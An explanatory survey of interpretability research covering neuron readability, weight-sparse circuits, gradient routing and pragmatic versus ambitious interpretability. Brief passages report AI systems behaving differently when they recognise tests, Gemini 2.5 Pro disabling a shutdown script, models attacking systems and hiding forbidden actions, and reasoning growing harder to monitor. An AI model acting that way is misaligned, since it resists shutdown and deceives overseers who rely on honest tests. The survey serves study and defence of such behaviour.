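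Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most relevant to a concept consistently responded to other concepts too. Each concept tended to produce activations within its own range, with little overlap. Changing only the activations in one range did much less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off. Activations in the middle of a neuron's range may therefore have functions that a description of its strongest activations would miss.

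### What neurons write

Most descriptions of neurons are about the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, instead studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They read each output vector with the J-lens, a technique for finding which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many token positions, and Anthropic reports that very noisy effects at some positions can corrupt the average.

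One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the same contribution in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs. An automatic description based on its inputs doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

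Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters for relating neurons in different layers, because earlier work had suggested that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer.

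Facts are harder to assign to single neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to that fact. A model may therefore store who wrote a book across many interpretable neurons, none of them essential on its own.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, interpret neurons from their weights without running the model on any text. Multiplying one of a neuron's weight vectors $w$ by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their method, ROTATE, looks at the kurtosis of these scores,

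$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{4}\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. If one score out of 100 is 10 and the others are 0, the kurtosis is about 98, but if half the scores are 1 and half are −1, it is only 1. In two older models, neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have unusually high kurtosis.

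ROTATE searches for a direction $v$, the same length as $w$ and close to it, whose scores have higher kurtosis. It minimises

$$L=-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The last part grows as $v$ turns away from $w$, which stops the search from settling on a direction unrelated to the neuron. The resulting direction is called a vocabulary channel. The method then hides the tokens that stand out in that channel and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

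Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. When they removed from a neuron's gate weights the channel that best matched a text, the neuron's activation on that text fell towards 0. Removing another channel had little effect. In another test, a language model chose which of five descriptions explained an activation. It picked the matching channel's description 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for descriptions of autoencoder features and 20% for guessing.

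These results support studying neurons directly, but they don't fit easily with the idea that a neuron has one main job. ROTATE treats each neuron as a bundle of dozens of channels. Many of these may be variations on one theme. For example, a neuron for American cities might have a channel for each region. If so, the two views are compatible. ROTATE also depends on weights aligning with the vocabulary, and the researchers chose layers where they align well.

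### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. At the end of November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the post reports the fewest neurons that can be kept at each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. This was a little-known group's first post on the forum LessWrong, so it deserves some caution, but the measurement is simple enough for others to check.

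In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
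| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Those neurons only have to account for the preference between two forms of a verb, with every other neuron held at its average, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts, with the rest set to zero. A researcher with a narrow question may need only a few hundred neurons, but a complete account of one token may require hundreds of thousands, and more as models grow.

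The post's results don't fully support its title. Cammarata's central claim is that neurons are readable, which could be true even if a model uses a huge number of them at once. inneratom-ai plan a separate study of whether 90% of neurons have one main job. For now, the replication mainly weakens the suggestion that sparsity makes neurons manageable.

Using a mixture-of-experts model also raises a problem. Expert neurons look very selective on the tokens that the router sends them, but the router may already have done much of the sorting. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. This result may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the test there.

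The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes the neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token and which they did not prune. Counting those neurons raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together instead, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. Both figures are still low compared with those for most of the dense models.

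### Descriptions and new situations

Another objection is that a neuron's label may not help people predict what a model will do, which is why they want interpretability. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt does. We learn little from knowing that a Colorado neuron is active if the prompt already mentions Denver.

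The choice of test data therefore matters a great deal. testingthewaters suggests trying random strings of words, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons that follow a clear pattern on ordinary web text might behave very differently on these. Goodfire's writing test uses new text, but it tests predictions of one neuron's activation rather than of the model's behaviour. The steering experiments by Arora and colleagues come closer to testing behaviour, because they changed the model's answers as the descriptions implied, though only for simple questions about capitals.

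Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. These results don't require every neuron to be readable, because the researchers could choose the ones that suited each task.

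## The view that models should be trained to have readable parts

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping different jobs in different places. But people design the rules of training, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out, so some researchers want to change those rules instead of searching finished models for parts. They have tried limiting the number of connections, controlling which weights learn from which text, and building layers from many specialised parts.

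### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, who also led the autoencoder study of GPT-4, and five others at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 ended up nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

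The researchers then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value vectors (a channel), or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. For each task, the researchers gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the loss low with as few nodes as possible. They mean-ablated the nodes that were off. Most of the reported circuits have a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

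At any loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model made it much worse at the task, so these few nodes were essential as well as sufficient.

### How one model closes a string

A string in Python that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

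1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number. Only the opening quote has a large key, so the head attends there and copies the value.
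4. A positive value makes the model write a double quote, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. The researchers are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about a bracket-counting circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections.

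The bracket circuit is better evidence that they understood something. The model has to close a list with two brackets if the list is inside another list, and with one if it isn't. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but the same two among 80 give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 that a single bracket gives among 20. So the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model does, and so do dense models of similar ability. This is the kind of test that testingthewaters asked for, because the explanation predicted an error on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

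### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros speed them up little. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in small models, some nodes do several jobs. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that single weights are easier to describe in sparse models than in dense ones.

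Because of this drawback, the OpenAI team also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They connected the two with bridges, which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention layer and MLP. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together, partly on mixed runs, in which either model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the other model does the rest. The final output has to match the dense model's.

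In a test with two four-layer models, the researchers found the sparse model's channel for quote type, changed it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that a bridge can be used to find directions that control the dense model's behaviour, but the dense model might still compute quote type differently from the sparse model.

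### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple children's stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but on a third task only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found that they often did not match what the full models were doing.

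One check used a nonsense task, in which the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

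Circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the full model. One head normally attends to the name, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it had kept only value channels that respond to names. Another node is positive on male names in the full model but became negative on female names after pruning.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. If both names are male, the second rule gives "her", which is wrong. The full model gets 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender right, so it cannot be relying on that rule. But when Drori pruned it 100 times, using only sentences with one male and one female name, many of the resulting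 circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

Normalization may be part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the last normalization step enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes can have a much bigger effect than they had in the full model. When Drori kept the original scaling, the circuits became much larger and generalised better in one model but worse in another, so keeping the scaling is not a complete fix.

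Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's mean ablation. Drori later suspected that this had made the circuits less faithful, so OpenAI's may be somewhat better. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems in that field and recommended testing circuits with random or adversarial ablations, as VPD does. Nobody can be confident that sparse models have smaller faithful circuits until someone repeats the comparison with ablations like these. Drori's criticism applies less to the bracket prediction, because the full model made the predicted error.

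### Steering a subject into chosen weights

Gradient routing keeps the weights dense but controls which of them each training text can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of the usual adjustments depending on the text's subject, so that what the model learned about one subject would end up in one part of the network, which people could then delete. The first version worked, but they acknowledged that it made a small language model much worse overall.

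Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this cost. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. If $\theta_{bio}$ stands for the reserved weights and $\theta_{rest}$ for all the others, the rules are

$$\text{biology articles: } \nabla_{\theta_{rest}}=0,\qquad \text{a tenth of the other articles: } \theta_{bio}=0 .$$

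Under the first rule, biology articles change only the reserved weights. The second rule switches those weights off so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

The model then predicted biology articles worse than models that had never seen them. This is possible because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology, and the reserved weights seem to have absorbed some of it. The researchers measured this absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, the model kept only as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish.

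They also fine-tuned the Wikipedia model on biology to see whether the knowledge was only hidden. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for making a finished model forget a subject, needed only 13 million. Gradient routing slowed learning of everything else by about 5% to 6%.

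In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a separate small MLP in every layer. When they switched off one subject's MLPs in a model with 800 million weights, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model never trained on it, and a little fine-tuning did not bring the ability back. The MLPs for several subjects also worked together, although training had never switched them all on for labelled text. The results held in models with up to 5 billion weights. Training took no more compute than usual, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues add that Anthropic has not used the method in its products and that nobody has worked out how to instruction-tune such a model.

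All of this work starts from a new model, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) modified three finished mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion weights in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. They trained the copies only on hazardous text and the original experts only on general text. A developer can delete the copies before releasing the model. The table shows the results for biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Both tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

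| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| With the new experts | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Without the new experts | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Without them, after more general training | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the experts lowered the general knowledge score by 2.9 points, leaving it 5.2 points below the original model's. Deletion also did not remove all of the targeted knowledge. In Intern-S2, another of the models, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts hardly changed it. A round of RMU on the weights left after the new experts were deleted lowered the score further, to 29.6%. Putting the new experts back raised it to 61.9%, so they held much of the biology knowledge, but some of it was in the other weights.

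Gradient routing produces parts that are essential for a subject chosen in advance, but it does not make them readable. Each of the four modules in the 800-million-weight model has 49 million weights, and knowing that one of them is for virology does not explain how that module works.

### Layers made of many experts

Expert layers let the model decide how to divide the work. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, designed one called a Mixture of Decoders to replace the MLPs in finished models. They thought that transcoders reproduce MLPs poorly because each active feature can add only one fixed direction to the output. In their layer, each active unit is a whole linear transformation:

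$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n W_n^{T} z,\qquad W_n=D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

Here $z$ holds the hidden activations of an ordinary dense MLP, and $a_n$ measures how active expert $n$ is. All the experts share the output matrix $D$, and each multiplies the outputs by its own list of factors, $c_n$. Only a few experts are active on each token. If the shared matrix gives (2, 3) and the only active expert has an activation of 1 and factors of 1.5 and −1, the layer outputs (3, −3). Sharing $D$ saves so many weights that a layer for GPT-2 small can have 21,490 experts.

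Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers for four models with up to 3 billion weights. With the same number of active units, their layers raised the language model's loss less than transcoders did. They also used the experts to detect properties of text and to steer the model, and found them about as specialised as transcoder features. But matching the number of active units favours the new design, because every active expert uses all the hidden activations in $z$, which remain dense and may be polysemantic. A layer for GPT-2 small also has about eight times as many weights as the MLP it replaces.

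Other groups build the specialisation in from the start. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept few neurons active in each expert and sent each token to the experts with the sparsest activations. They report that their model predicts text better than GPT-2 and has more interpretable units than sparse autoencoders do. *EMO* (2026) makes all the tokens in a document share a small pool of experts, so that the pool can later run without the other experts on similar documents. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already be less polysemantic than dense layers, so part of the benefit may come without special design.

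### Whether readable models explain the ones people use

The more readable these designs are, the less they resemble the models people use. Deleting experts works in models with up to 35 billion weights, but each expert contains millions of weights and is treated as one part. Sparse training produces parts small enough to explain one by one, but OpenAI's researchers do not expect sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. In a comment on the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits. The goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

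The researchers reply that sparse and dense models may learn similar solutions, so a sparse model can suggest what to look for in a dense one. They found that the two kinds of model have trouble with the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence, since models that work differently can have trouble with the same tokens. The bracket error is stronger evidence, because a circuit in a sparse model helped the researchers find a mistake that dense models also make. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, or to bridge a sparse model to a leading one for a single topic such as deception. Neither plan requires assuming that the two models work alike, as long as researchers test each prediction on the dense model. So far they have tested predictions only for brackets, quotes and colons, in small models.

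## The view that a complete account is not the right goal

Using a sparse model to study deception in a leading model would leave nearly everything else about the leading model unexplained. Many researchers now think that is fine, and that trying to explain everything is a mistake. They have different reasons for thinking so, which are easy to confuse:

- Large networks have no neat units, so there is nothing to find.
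- The units exist, but researchers can't find them soon enough to help make powerful AI systems safe.
- People can do what they need to do without knowing the units, whether or not they exist.

Only the claim that there are no neat units is about the internal structure of networks. Whether researchers have enough time depends on the cost of the work and the speed of AI progress, and whether they need the units depends on their goal. Stopping one bad behaviour requires less knowledge than proving that a model will never deceive anyone.

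### The complex-systems argument

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and many weak, nonlinear connections between them. It recommends that AI researchers look for patterns at a higher level, as meteorologists and psychologists do. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of every neuron.

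Part of the argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The size of a language model's weights is a good argument against explaining the whole model in a paragraph, but a complete account can be longer than that. An operating system doesn't fit in a paragraph either, yet programmers can look up one part of it at a time. The size of the weights doesn't settle whether language models also have parts that people can understand one at a time.

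The comparison with weather also has a weakness. Air molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so averages like temperature and pressure lose little that matters to a forecaster. Training gives every neuron different weights, so an average over neurons could lose a lot. Brains are a closer comparison, and neuroscientists are having a similar debate. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) notes that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation and suggests that the field may need a new concept of understanding.

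*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. It argues that biologists haven't given up, so AI researchers shouldn't either. Researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which helps, but the people who designed the networks did not design the weights.

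AI Frontiers also cites two earlier studies. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an older language model, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Both studies show that an explanation can be too narrow, and the second shows that finding one can be slow, but neither shows that a better explanation doesn't exist.

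The essay calls it an assumption that models reason through specific processes people can grasp. Supporters of mechanistic interpretability partly agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, but they call this a hypothesis.

As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. Its developers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. A pattern that represents honesty is still a feature, so this approach requires finding some of a model's features, but not all of them.

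### When a simple probe beat sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts were disguised by jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text, such as a dangerous instruction whose words the model was asked to count. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

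The simplest detector was a linear probe, which computes

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

from a residual stream vector $x$, with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. The alternative was a probe that could use only a few autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues expected this to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn coincidences in the training data.

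The opposite happened on the unfamiliar prompts. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on them, meaning that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts properly. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

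The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$ instead of on $x$ itself. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts, but by 0.048 on new kinds, or 0.039 with an autoencoder trained on chat data. The reconstruction had apparently lost information about harmful intent.

The comparison slightly understates how useful the autoencoders were. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers used discoveries like this to clean up the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

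Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether models contain a set of "true concepts" at all, and their experiment can't settle this. The result could mean that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or that the autoencoder learned those concepts badly. The linear probe shows that a single direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but this direction could be a mixture of many concepts. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority because of this experiment and other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget things.

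### Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

The same team announced a broader change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards solving it. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, even if these explain nothing about mechanisms.

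Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from the model's activations:

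$$v=h_{test}-h_{real},\qquad h'=h-\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, and nobody had to work out how the model recognised tests.

Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the vector $v$ contains something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it causes the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but say it is important to check for such side effects. Checking requires some understanding of what the vector does, so questions about mechanisms can arise even with a simple method.

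Another case needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a model almost completely is still far out of reach. The obstacles they mention include superposition, autoencoders' persistent errors, and backup parts that hide the effects of ablation. Models also increasingly work as agents that use tools over many steps, which makes their algorithms more complicated. Training readable models from the start shows no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading models. But they can't rule out that a more ambitious approach would work with enough time, and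 they want some researchers to keep trying.

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) arrives in two to five. Some critics think this is the wrong way to choose scientific projects. One of them, commenting on the team's post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

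In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks have some understandable structure, which drives their main behaviours, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. If so, methods that work on the main behaviours will continue to leave part of the network's performance unexplained. We would see the same pattern if that part were also understandable but nobody had found the right method yet. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

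### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known group trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction.

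Most of the reasons for this view concern what Anthropic needs now. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful for catching such behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

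Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to produce, while methods that turn internal activity into text are making progress. Anthropic already uses such methods in its monitoring, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such method. It starts with two copies of the language model. One learns to turn an activation vector $h$ into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone:

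$$h\;\rightarrow\;\text{description}\;\rightarrow\;\hat h .$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked its findings with independent methods.

This method describes what information the model has at one point, but not which weights or neurons produced it. The training directly rewards descriptions from which the other copy can rebuild the vector, not descriptions that are true or readable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model can make things up. It also argues that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks favours methods that beat simple baselines over methods that produce understanding.

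### The case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment provides a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Gao thinks this advantage matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be hiding its real goals.

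He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. One commenter on Gao's post adds that training a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever triggers the signal. Understanding the cause might let developers fix it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues also see better-targeted edits as a reason to decompose weights.

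Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody has a completely precise definition of it. But he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it, for example with simulation tests like the one Tigges and colleagues later ran on neurons. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows of. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room for progress, although we would also expect zero scores if the goal were unattainable. His main example of progress is the small circuits in OpenAI's sparse models, but Drori's later replication has made it less certain that such circuits are faithful.

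Another commenter doubts that the goal makes sense, because no person could hold all of a model's details in mind. Answering one question with certainty would be just as hard, since researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If they settle for answers that are probably right, the commenter sees little reason to call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a strong objection to demanding certainty, but a list of readable units could still make the answers much more reliable.

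The difficulty isn't only a matter of scale. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes attempts by the Alignment Research Center to fully understand tiny networks. One kind of network has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With 16 neurons and a list of 10 numbers, it has

$$16+16^2+10\times16=432$$

weights. The researchers put substantial effort into this network and failed to understand it fully. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 weights.

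Under their very strict standard, an explanation has to let somebody work out the network's accuracy from its structure, without testing it on examples. Anyone can guess that a network choosing among 10 positions is right 10% of the time, but this leaves its much higher accuracy unexplained. A full explanation has to leave no more surprise than the training process accounts for. Somebody could probably describe what every neuron does and still fall short, so the result is better evidence that complete explanations are hard than that units don't exist.

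### Why the changes of priority say little about units

Two leading laboratories have moved away from complete decomposition, but this is probably only weak evidence that neat units don't exist, since the laboratories might well have done the same if the units existed and were hard to find. Suppose someone thinks neat units are as likely to exist as not. If the laboratories had a 90% chance of changing course without such units and a 70% chance with them, the change should raise this person's probability that there are no units from 50% to only 56%. These numbers are invented, but the real chances of changing course in the two cases may not be much further apart, since most of Lindsey's reasons would apply even if every neuron were readable.

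The two decisions are also not independent. DeepMind's main example was the work of Lindsey's team, and Lindsey gave feedback on the DeepMind post before publication.

Years of failed attempts to remove the autoencoders' errors are better evidence against neat units than the decisions themselves, but they count mainly against one way of looking for such units. Cammarata argues that the field went wrong when it stopped studying networks directly and began trying to extract lists of hypothesised features. He says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If he is right, the method caused the failures, and a complete account may be less distant than DeepMind thought. The practical methods will still work as well as they do now even if he is wrong.

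Looking for units can also be useful without a complete account. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, published ten days before Anthropic's update, partly concerns methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying neurons helped them see how. A developer who checked only whether the model still answered questions about cybersecurity correctly could easily have missed this.

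## Which layers, heads and other architectural parts a model can lose

Engineers divided the transformer into layers, attention heads and MLPs, but the model learns in training what each part does, and a function can span several parts. For example, the pair of subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found for attending to recent tokens works across several heads. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that attention heads can do the work of an MLP layer, so one could rewrite any transformer with attention alone, though it would need several orders of magnitude more heads.

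Researchers can test whether a part is necessary by removing it from a trained model or by training a new model without it. The two tests can give different results because a trained model has adjusted its other weights to the part, while a new model can learn to do the same job in another way. A part can therefore be essential to one model even though a model trained without it does just as well.

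### Ranking layers for removal

Removing a layer means skipping it, so that the next layer reads the residual stream unchanged. Many methods first remove the layers that change the stream least. *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced the best-known score, block influence:

$$BI_i = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i\cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the stream vector entering layer $i$ and $x_{i+1}$ is the vector leaving it. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so a layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores 0.

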